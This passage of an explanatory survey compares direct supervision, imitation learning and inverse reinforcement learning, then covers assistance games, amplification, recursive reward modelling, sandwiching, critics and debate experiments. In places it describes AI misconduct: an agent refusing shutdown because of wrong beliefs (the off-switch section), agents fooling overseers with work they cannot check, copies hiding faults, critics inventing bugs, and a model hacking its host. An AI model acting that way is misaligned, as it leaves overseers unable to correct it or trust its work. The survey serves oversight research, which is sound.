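A few lines of code turn a description of H's policy into any of the three. Reversing the correct explanation is also easy. A builder who likes towers and plans well behaves just like one who hates towers and plans as badly as possible, and the two explanations are about equally simple. An agent that adopted the reversed explanation would work against everything H wants.

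The proof assumes a programming language in which these basic operations are short. It also assumes the observer knows H's policy perfectly, so more data would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the correct explanation is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to record H's biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

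IRL can still work, but the theorem shows that it needs assumptions about people's goals or rationality that cannot be learned from observing their behaviour. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions.

### Wrong assumptions about H

Designers therefore have to assume something about how H chooses, and the assumption will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors are harmless for three models of H: perfect optimality, the maximum-causal-entropy model, and Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action a in situation s is proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the total reward H can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably H picks the better option.

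| Model of H | Errors that still give the right optimal policy | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if H takes the best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

Boltzmann rationality tolerates the widest range of errors, but it fails if H has a habit of choosing something worse than the best action.

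All three models break down if the algorithm uses the wrong discount factor or has a wrong model of what H's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one, and two rewards that far apart have almost nothing in common. This result is much worse than Skalse and Abate presumed in their 2022 paper, where they expected a small error in the discount factor or in the effects of H's actions to produce a similar policy.

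Potential shaping helps explain why. If the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.99, the reward it infers can include any shaping that cancels out at 0.99. If A plans with the true factor, 0.98, each visit to a situation s′ adds a bonus of (0.99 − 0.98)Φ(s′). A potential of 1,000 adds 10 points per visit, and nothing in H's behaviour limits the size of Φ.

Small errors in measuring H's policy can be just as damaging. If H only slightly prefers one outcome to another, it chooses between them almost at random, so a tiny error can make the algorithm infer the opposite preference.

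These theorems describe what can happen in the worst case, but not how often IRL goes badly wrong. They cover environments with finitely many situations and actions, and allow almost any reward. A narrower set of candidate rewards might exclude the worst cases, but the designers would have to be sure that it still included the true one. Skalse and Abate conclude that designers should examine inferred rewards carefully, and suggest combining IRL with other sources of information.

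### A reward on transcripts or on the world

Even if the algorithm gets H's preferences right, the reward has to take some concrete form, such as a function that maps a transcript to a number. Christiano points out that such a function is itself a direct supervisor, so it can be fooled by a copied picture, just as H can.

Alternatively, the reward could apply to states of the world. A would predict the outcome of each plan, including whether the resulting picture would be derivative, and choose the plan with the best outcome. A would then use its knowledge to reject copies, so the information gap between A and H would not matter. But this only works if A plans with an explicit model of the world, and if the reward function can identify an "original picture" in that model. An ordinary language model has no separate world model that designers could attach such a reward to. Christiano is unsure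 whether agents with such a model will be competitive. He considers this the most serious problem for IRL, and thinks direct supervision is more promising unless someone solves it.

Recent IRL work on language models mostly learns rewards for text. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of IRL under standard assumptions, so designers can recover a reward for each token from a fine-tuned model and use it for further training. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an adversarial method to learn a reward for reasoning, then trains the model on its own attempts.

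*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes an algorithm that alternates between adjusting the reward to score demonstrations above the model's own answers and training the model to score higher. The argument for the extra work is that the known bounds on the losses from cloning the demonstrations grow with the square of the task's length, while a model trained on a reward can depart from the demonstrations in ways that still serve their purpose.

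Other methods try to make the reward easier to inspect. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) builds it from a small set of features of the whole response. Training on this reward improved both a base model and one that had already been fine-tuned. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the reward as a program, which an evolutionary search refines until it fits the expert's transcripts. The resulting rewards were highly accurate and produced strong agents on three benchmarks, including one that involves operating Android phones.

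Designers who read such a reward may notice that nothing in it concerns originality. They would still have to find a feature that detects copying, which is as hard for them as it was for H.

### Assistance games

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues make the strongest case for inferring rewards, and they don't want A to settle on one reward. Rohin Shah's summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible* lists its three principles. A machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and treat human behaviour as its ultimate source of information about them.

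Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016, turns these principles into a game for two players. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. H and A act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_A; θ)

where a_H and a_A are their actions and θ describes H's goal. H knows θ and A does not. Both try to maximise the expected total reward, so A gains nothing by merely appearing helpful.

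In ordinary IRL, H acts as if A weren't there, and A watches first and acts later. In an assistance game, H can teach, for instance by building a short, stable tower on purpose, and A can ask questions. Take the agent that can make its tower tall or stable but not both, and suppose the quality H prefers is worth 10 points and the other 1. If A considers both equally likely, a guess is worth 5.5 points on average. If asking a question subtracts 1 point, asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so A asks. Once A is more than 8/9 sure which quality H prefers, a guess is worth more than 9, and A builds without asking.

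Uncertainty also gives A a reason to let H switch it off. In the off-switch game, A can take an action worth u, shut itself down for 0, or wait while H decides whether to allow the action. Suppose A assigns a 60% chance to u being 10 and a 40% chance to u being −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If H always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If H decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so A should still wait unless H is wrong more than 40% of the time.

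Critics object that this deference depends on A's beliefs. Ryan Carey showed that an agent with wrong beliefs about H's reward may disobey an order to shut down. He argued that an off switch is a last resort, so it should work even if A's beliefs are wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that A will eventually learn all it can about H, and will then pursue its best estimate as single-mindedly as an agent with a fixed goal would.

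Shah replies that an agent with nothing left to learn is dangerous only if it has learned the wrong thing. In his book, Russell recommends that A never rule out any goal, and that it consider more complicated hypotheses when the simple ones explain H's behaviour badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may take too much computation. However, Skalse and Abate's results are a reason not to rely too heavily on this approach. A learns θ through a model of how H behaves, and if the model is wrong, more observation can make A confident of the wrong goal.

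### Tests of assistance games

Earlier experiments with assistance games used small grids and around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Minecraft in which a human builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and both lose a point for each mistake.

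An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Most of its early attempts to place or break blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded this way might learn to stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

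AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves during training. With a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the human's actions fell from 200 to 158. In a second test with a more realistic simulated human, AssistanceZero saved about 65 human actions per house, compared with about 4 for an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert helper.

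Real people rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. The raters were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human feedback, partly because a single move, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge on its own.

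A reward defined on the world requires an agent that plans with explicit predictions, and AssistanceZero is close to that kind of agent. But its reward was easy to compute because the simulator had the plan of every house. Ordinary requests to a language model don't come with a plan. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models can recognise that a request is ambiguous but rarely ask for clarification, and training that doesn't reward admitting ambiguity teaches them to hide that they have recognised it.

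In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have a language model do the calculation from the tower example. The model lists several things the user might want, estimates how much an answer would improve its next action, and asks only if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, the model using the calculation asked for clarification less often when the user could correct its answer afterwards. But the users in these experiments were also language models, and the method looks only one question ahead.

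Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models directly on assistance games. One model would play a user whose task the assistant has to discover, and another, which knows the task, would judge the result. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low reward from the judge. But because the judge would supervise the assistant directly, the assistant could still exploit anything it knew that the judge did not. For coding, they suggest using a set of tests as the goal and hiding some of them from the simulated user. The assistant then has a reason to look for bugs that the user would miss, at least those the hidden tests can detect.

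## Choosing between the three sources and combining them

Which source of reward suits a task depends mostly on what H and A are able to do.

| Question | Direct supervision | Imitation learning | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must H be able to do the task? | No | Yes | Only well enough to reveal its goal |
| Must A be able to do it H's way? | No | Yes | No |
| Must H be able to judge work it did not produce? | Yes, including anything only A knows about it | No | No, but the inferred reward must |
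| Can A do better than H? | Yes, as far as H can recognise better work | Rarely | Yes, if the inferred reward is right |
| What does each label cost? | One judgment per scored attempt, for as long as training lasts | One complete performance of the task, which designers can reuse | One complete performance, plus the computation to fit a reward |
| What does a typical error look like? | Work that looks better to H than it is | A failed attempt at H's method | Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal |

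### Three tasks

Direct supervision suits the task of finding a short mathematical proof. H may be unable to find a proof that it could check in ten minutes, and if A writes the proof in a formal language, a program can check it. Imitation would limit A to theorems that H can prove, and there is no hidden goal for IRL to infer. H still has to read the formal statement of the theorem, because A could prove something slightly different from what H meant.

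Choosing among the three is harder for a long research report. Suppose H needs 40 hours to write one and 8 hours to check one carefully. In 400 hours, H could then produce 10 demonstrations or 50 judgments. If the demonstrations are only finished reports, they also leave out the reading behind them, so A may learn to cite sources in the right style without learning to read them. Judgments are the better main source of feedback, but H needs the transcript as well as the report to tell whether A ignored a source that contradicts the conclusion. Finished reports also reveal little about how much detail H would give up for brevity, but H could show this by comparing a few drafts.

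In a customer conversation, an experienced employee can serve as H, A can write the same replies, and the company may already have thousands of records. Imitation is therefore easy, while rewarding A for customers' ratings would teach it to promise refunds the company doesn't owe. The main danger is an imitation gap. If employees look up each account in a database that A can't open, A will learn to state account details it can't know. IRL could help with the smaller problem of working out what a particular customer wants.

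### Christiano's ranking and its critics

Christiano considers all three sources promising but puts direct supervision ahead of IRL, at least until someone finds a better way to represent an inferred reward. He expects IRL to remain useful within direct supervision. An agent that has to earn H's approval needs to understand what H values, and H's behaviour is evidence of that.

Rohin Shah agreed that direct supervision was the most likely way forward. He found the arguments against the other two sources strong because they apply even when H is smarter than A. But he thought the information gap between A and H was a major issue and the best argument for tools that show how A reaches its decisions. He also had doubts about oversampling high-stakes decisions, and pointed out that designers might not need to solve the problem if they stopped building agents by optimising a reward.

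Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, prefers imitation, provided that A imitates a human working with copies of the current AI. He asks how a model with a perfect score would behave. A perfect imitator answers as this assisted human would. In the limit, the assisted human amounts to a huge tree of humans consulting one another, and designers can choose and instruct those humans. Nobody knows how a model with a perfect approval score would behave, and the answer that H rates highest may exploit H's weaknesses. H could write its own answer first and then rate how close A's comes to it, but Hubinger doubts that this would help, since reading A's answer could still influence H.

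One commenter objected that a model could return exactly the right answers and also hack the computer it runs on. Hubinger replied by defining the model's output to include every channel through which it can act. He also accepts that imitation may be less competitive. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), he expects imitation of human language to be competitive for mental work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control.

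Real imitators are imperfect, and training on harmless demonstrations can make a model less safe. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 20,480 correct solutions to maths problems, each with a long chain of reasoning. The models became more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after writing that the answer was "for educational purposes". The effect was much smaller when the solutions came without the reasoning.

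Wei Dai asked Christiano why he wanted to use reinforcement learning at all. Christiano replied that he didn't see how an agent trained without it could be competitive, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. Dai later asked what reinforcement learning would add if H could demonstrate the task. He knew of three usual reasons for preferring it: nobody can demonstrate the task, judgments are easier to get than demonstrations, or the designers want A to outperform the demonstrator. None seemed to apply to Christiano's plan, in which a human with AI help could demonstrate the task at the level A was supposed to reach.

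A further reason, which Dai later summarised from their correspondence, is that once H is beyond what A's network can represent, the closest copy of H may not be a good agent, as in the block tower example. Dai suggested that H could simplify its demonstrations to suit A. Like a teacher, H would find the right level by trial and error, making the demonstrations harder until A stops learning and then easier again. William Saunders, who took part in the same correspondence, would use imitation wherever it works and approval only where it doesn't.

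### Experiments that compare the two

The best-known comparison favours rewards over demonstrations. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) took a model with 11 billion parameters that had already had some fine-tuning. They trained it further with either more demonstrations or rewards for correct results, using equal amounts of computation. One task was to combine the values of four playing cards into an expression equal to 24, and the other was to follow directions through city streets. The tests changed something that had stayed fixed in training. For example, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

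| What changed in the test | Starting model | More demonstrations | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the face cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Words for directions (share of correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Colour of the cards, shown as images | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City, shown as images | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

More demonstrations made the model worse than it had been at the start in every test, while rewards made it better.

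But Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the demonstrations may have been at fault. They repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their fine-tuned models also failed when the instructions renamed the moves, but did almost as well as in training when the scoring program still accepted the old names. The models could still solve the puzzles, but had learned to ignore the instructions because these had never varied in training. Lin and colleagues therefore varied the instructions and added worked reasoning to the demonstrations. The table shows success rates for a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters.

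| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed 1 to 4 | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, new face values | Cards, five instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| Answers, varied instructions | 89% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| Worked reasoning | 80% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| Worked reasoning, varied instructions | 98% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
| Rewards, after a few demonstrations | 69% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

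Varied instructions helped the model handle new names, and worked reasoning helped it solve harder puzzles. With both, imitation did better than rewards in all four tests. A Llama model gave similar results, except that rewards did better with five cards (37% against 23%).

Training may also have stopped too early in some comparisons. After one pass through the maths solutions, Ren and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model was much better at maths but had improved little in other subjects and got worse in some. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding benchmark. Ren and colleagues did not train a model on rewards for comparison.

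Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared imitation and reinforcement learning with equal amounts of data. Reinforcement learning on maths problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. The model made eight attempts at each problem, whereas studies of imitation often provide one correct solution. With one solution per problem, imitation did worse than reinforcement learning. With as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, imitation came close. Adding about 98,000 failed attempts, which brought the total to the same number as in reinforcement learning, made the results equal. The best mixture for imitation took 90% of its solutions from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, and it produced better results than reinforcement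 learning.

These results contradict the claim that imitation only memorises, but designers may still need rewards. Lin and colleagues' worked reasoning and most of Hou and colleagues' best mixture came from models that had trained on rewards for the same tasks, and imitation could then pass on what those models had learned. All the tasks also had answers that a program could check, so the results provide little evidence about work such as research reports or customer conversations.

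### Where checking is easier than producing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why using a reward model helps even when it is fitted to the same data that could train the main model directly. They trained models to summarise texts, using human comparisons between pairs of summaries. One method directly trained the model to make the preferred summary in each pair more likely relative to the other. The other method fitted a reward model to the same pairs, had the summariser write 25 new summaries of each text, and trained the summariser on the ones the reward model ranked best and worst. Both methods used the same starting model and training algorithm. With GPT-4o as the judge, the reward-model method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether it used all the comparisons or only a fraction of them.

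The new summaries contained no new human judgments, so the second method had no more information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, the two methods should produce the same model. Their explanation is that a rule for recognising good work can be simpler than a rule for producing it. In a maze, recognising a good route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to go at every point. A small set of comparisons may be enough to teach an agent to recognise good routes but not to produce them, and the agent can then learn the turns through practice, using reinforcement learning.

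If this is right, the advantage should disappear when producing is as easy as checking. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they used two-word summaries, and the reward model raised the win rate by only about 1 point. Second, they scored each summary by how many words it shared, in the same order, with a reference summary written by a person. Checking is then no easier than writing, because a judge that knows the reference could write it out. In this test, the reward model brought no improvement.

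The same reasoning supports IRL over cloning. If H's goal is simpler than the behaviour that achieves it, a few demonstrations may reveal the goal without covering every situation A will face. The reasoning also suggests that reinforcement learning is more useful for writing a proof than for writing a one-line reply to a customer.

However, a simple check can also be wrong. Christiano and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, traced a disagreement about human feedback to this point. Wentworth held that evaluating is no easier than producing until the evaluator is nearly perfect. The summarisation experiments don't settle this, because they measured how good the summaries looked to a judge, not whether the judge was deceived.

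### Demonstrations first, judgments afterwards

Developers of language models usually combine the sources. They fine-tune the model on demonstrations, then have it make its own attempts and reward the good ones. The demonstrations help because direct supervision has nothing to reinforce until A does something right. When Chu and colleagues skipped the demonstrations, every training run failed, because the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the scoring program couldn't extract a result. Lin and colleagues' models also struggled to earn any reward until they had trained on demonstrations for ten steps. A base model that already follows instructions may not need training on demonstrations first.

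The judgments in turn let A improve on H, and choose a method that H never uses. To keep A from drifting too far from the demonstrations, designers often subtract a penalty in the second stage, so that A maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the policy that A learned by imitation and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy then gives each transcript τ a probability proportional to

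π₀(τ) × e^(R(τ)/β)

Suppose that after imitating H, A stacks blocks slowly in only 1 of every 1,000 attempts. Its slow towers always stand, earning a reward of 1, and its fast ones always fall, earning 0. With β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds of stacking slowly by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, so the best policy stacks slowly 96% of the time. With β = 0.2, the factor is only e⁵ ≈ 148, and the best policy stacks slowly 13% of the time. A stronger penalty therefore keeps more of H's method, including the parts that don't work for A.

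A also has to find the slow towers during training. In 5,000 attempts, it will almost certainly build at least one. But if A has imitated H for so long that it is slow only once in a million attempts, the chance of building one in 5,000 attempts is about 0.5%. Chu and colleagues saw a similar failure when they started reinforcement learning from a model that had been fine-tuned too much. The model kept applying the rule from the demonstrations, and rewards could not restore its performance under new rules.

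Designers can also mix the two sources throughout training, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) do in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent sees the situations the expert passed through, but not the expert's actions. It follows the expert while that seems useful, and relies on its own experience once it can do better. If the agent can't make the expert's moves, the algorithm looks for another route to a situation the expert reached later. In simulated environments, the agent earned up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement learning method. When its available moves differed from the expert's, it learned up to 64% faster than the comparison methods.

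None of these combinations removes the information gap. Even if H demonstrates only original pictures, the second stage still rewards any copies that H can't recognise. Hubinger's argument for imitation also stops applying once A trains on ratings, since the best policy then depends on what H rates highly. The penalty limits how far A can move towards what H rates highly, but it also limits useful improvements.

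## Building an overseer from a human and AI tools

Christiano assumes an overseer H that is smarter than the agent A. A human can fill this role while A is weak. Later the human will need help, which Christiano proposes to get from copies of A.

### One cycle of amplification

Christiano explained how this would work in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. A human begins by training a weak AI. Once the AI's abilities are comparable to the human's, the human uses several copies of it as assistants, and this team evaluates the AI as it trains further. Every improvement in the AI also improves the assistants, so the overseer has a chance of staying ahead. Christiano expects that by the end the overseer will consist mostly of copies of the AI it oversees, and the human's part will be minimal.

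Researchers call this amplification, and Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a human who answers questions with access to a model M. Suppose a programmer has trained a model M₁ to write and review single functions. The next model, M₂, has to handle patches of 2,000 lines, which the programmer has no time to read. One cycle then goes like this:

1. The programmer splits the review of a patch into small questions, such as whether a certain function copes with an empty file.
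2. Copies of M₁ answer the questions, and further copies check whether the functions fit together.
3. The programmer combines the answers into a score for the patch, and the score is M₂'s reward.
4. When M₂ has learned to write and review patches, copies of it replace M₁ as assistants, and the programmer can start to evaluate whole programs.

For this to work, the programmer has to be able to judge the patch correctly using answers that M₁ can get right. The copies of M₁ also have to report what they find, since a copy that hides a fault makes the score unreliable. And the team has to gain more ability from its assistants than the next model gains from its training. If the programmer and the copies of M₁ can reliably review 3,000 lines, they can judge the work of a model that writes 2,000. But if a longer training run produced a model that wrote 10,000, they would be rewarding work they couldn't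 judge. The developers would then have to train in smaller steps or give the programmer more help.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls the repeated procedure iterated amplification. It builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones, without an external reward function. In the paper's experiments it learned complex behaviour efficiently, but these experiments used only algorithmic environments, which are much tidier than a software project. In Hubinger's version, M learns by imitating Amp(M), which also inspects M during training.

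### Splitting a judgment into easier ones

Leike and colleagues apply the same idea to reward models and call it recursive reward modelling. In each round, the previous agent helps the user evaluate the new agent's work, and the user's judgments train the reward model that scores the new agent. The previous agent might provide background information, summarise a large amount of data, or answer a smaller question that the user has separated out.

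One proposed example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. The user can't read every draft, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, though few could write the novel. For an agent that writes research papers, assistants would check whether it ran the experiments correctly, whether the results are new, and whether the paper reports them accurately.

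Leike and colleagues use logic to describe what an assistant adds. Without one, the agent proposes a result x and the user checks some condition φ(x), so the two of them can solve problems of the form

∃x φ(x)

which means "there is an x for which φ(x) holds". Finding a round trip that visits every town on a road map exactly once is a problem of this kind, since such a trip is hard to find and easy to check. With an assistant, they can move on to

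∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

or "there is an x for which φ(x, y) holds whatever y is". Let x be a program, y an input, and φ(x, y) the condition that the program handles the input correctly. The user can't try every input, but an assistant can search for one that crashes the program, and then the user only has to run the program on that input. Each further level of assistance adds another alternation between "there is" and "whatever".

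Some judgments are harder to divide. The parts have to cover everything that matters, because the agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. Parts that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. If one edit writes passwords to a log file and another makes the log public, a reviewer who sees one edit at a time may approve both. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for aspects it leaves out, or that users could judge a division by its real-world outcomes. This should catch omissions that an assistant can think of, but it helps less with a judgment such as whether a novel is good, where someone may have to read the whole book.

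They also leave open whether errors accumulate from round to round. If each round had an independent 95% chance of producing a trustworthy agent, all ten of ten rounds would succeed only about 60% of the time. Training might instead reduce small mistakes, for example if some agents learn to look for them. If so, one could argue by induction, one round at a time, that the last agent is aligned.

### Sandwiching

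Developers would like to test such a team before they depend on it, but nobody can grade its verdicts on questions that no expert can answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Experimenters choose a task that the model does better than the judges but worse than available experts. The judges evaluate the model's work with AI help, and the experimenters then check their verdicts against the experts' answers, which are withheld until the end. If unaided judges are right 60% of the time, experts 90% and aided judges 75%, the help has closed half the gap.

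*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early experiment of this kind. People answered questions about a story under a time limit, with a language model as their assistant. The experimenters warned them that the assistant was very unlikely to contradict itself, so one mistake could affect everything it wrote afterwards. Participants could reset the assistant to clear its earlier answers, and the experimenters suggested searching the story to check that the assistant's quotations were real.

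### Critics that find flaws and critics that invent them

A critic is an assistant that only looks for flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who saw a model's critiques found more flaws in answers than people without them, and took about the same time overall. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but they also found more serious ones. The assisted people edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used, and they rated the answers lower.

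Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained critic models at OpenAI to review code. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. But they sometimes described bugs that did not exist, which could lead a person into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

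Training can encourage a critic to invent flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the problems in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was

1 − |its score − the expert's score|

so a verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 got full reward, even if the problems it listed were imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's reports, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

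This also gave them a working version of the amplification cycle. The verifier's scores rewarded a model that wrote proofs. As the proofs improved, the verifier began to miss errors, so Shao and colleagues ran it many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every problem it reported. If a single run has a 20% chance of finding a certain error, and the runs are independent, ten runs have an 89% chance. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough reports of a problem, and full marks if no run found a real one. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. Shao and colleagues then used the labels to train a better verifier. In the last two rounds this process replaced human labelling entirely, and checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.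 On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90.

Proofs are well suited to this, because a reader can check one alleged gap without redoing the whole proof. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested more generally whether judging a critique is easier than writing one. They gave 32 people multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. On maths questions, people who answered directly were right 66% of the time, those who compared two earlier answers 83%, and those who also compared two critiques of those answers 91%. A majority vote among answers took about the same total effort as this last stage but was right only 82% of the time, so the gain did not come just from more work.

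Wen and colleagues then tried harder maths questions, with answers and critiques from a 72-billion-parameter model. The model got 63% right, and people on their own got 44%. People who read the model's answers reached 69%, and those who also read its critiques reached 70%. Adding another layer, critiques of the critiques, lowered this to 66%. Nearly all the improvement came from reading the model's answers, which falls short of the hope that overseers can keep adding layers as their agents improve.

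### Debate

Suppose a research report contains 1,000 claims and the judge has time to check one. A critic can flag a claim as false, but the judge also needs to know whether the critic is right. In a debate, one model defends the report and another attacks it, and each can answer the other, so they should narrow their disagreement to a point the judge can check. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that it's harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Developers can also train debaters by rewarding them for winning, but debate may help a judge even without that training.

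Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. This resembles ordinary human feedback, where the judge hears only the agent's argument. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters and consultants could read. They were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with human consultants. Accuracy did not clearly differ between AI debaters (78%) and AI consultants (80%). The AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as the human debaters did, and the AI consultants were much worse than the human consultants at arguing for a wrong answer.

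Newer models argue better. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had GPT-4o argue about COVID-19 claims before 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known topics in science and technology. In five experiments with 507 people, they made sure about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The table shows how often judges were right before and after hearing the arguments.

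| Experiment | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The COVID-19 experiment suggests why consultancy does badly. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates. For sceptical judges, debate's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

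Carro and colleagues' judges still gave the wrong verdict in more than 40% of debates, so their verdicts would make a very noisy reward. Designers could keep only the confident verdicts. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the pooled data. Designers could also combine verdicts from several judges. When groups voted, with more weight given to confident members, debate raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

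Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In the story experiment, a debater could help just by quoting text the judge had never seen. In this paper's experiments, the judge saw the full problem and answer, and had to label the answer correct or incorrect. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids. Test cases and answer keys supplied the ground truth.

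A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. In debate, another instance of the same model served as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer, so neither had to defend a position it judged false. After two rounds of arguments, a weaker model gave the verdict. Consultancy was the same procedure without the critic.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that approves of everything. For each of the two labels,

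F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for the label "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. A judge that approves 63 of the correct answers and rejects 21 of the 30 wrong ones has F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.72, and a macro-F1 of 0.81.

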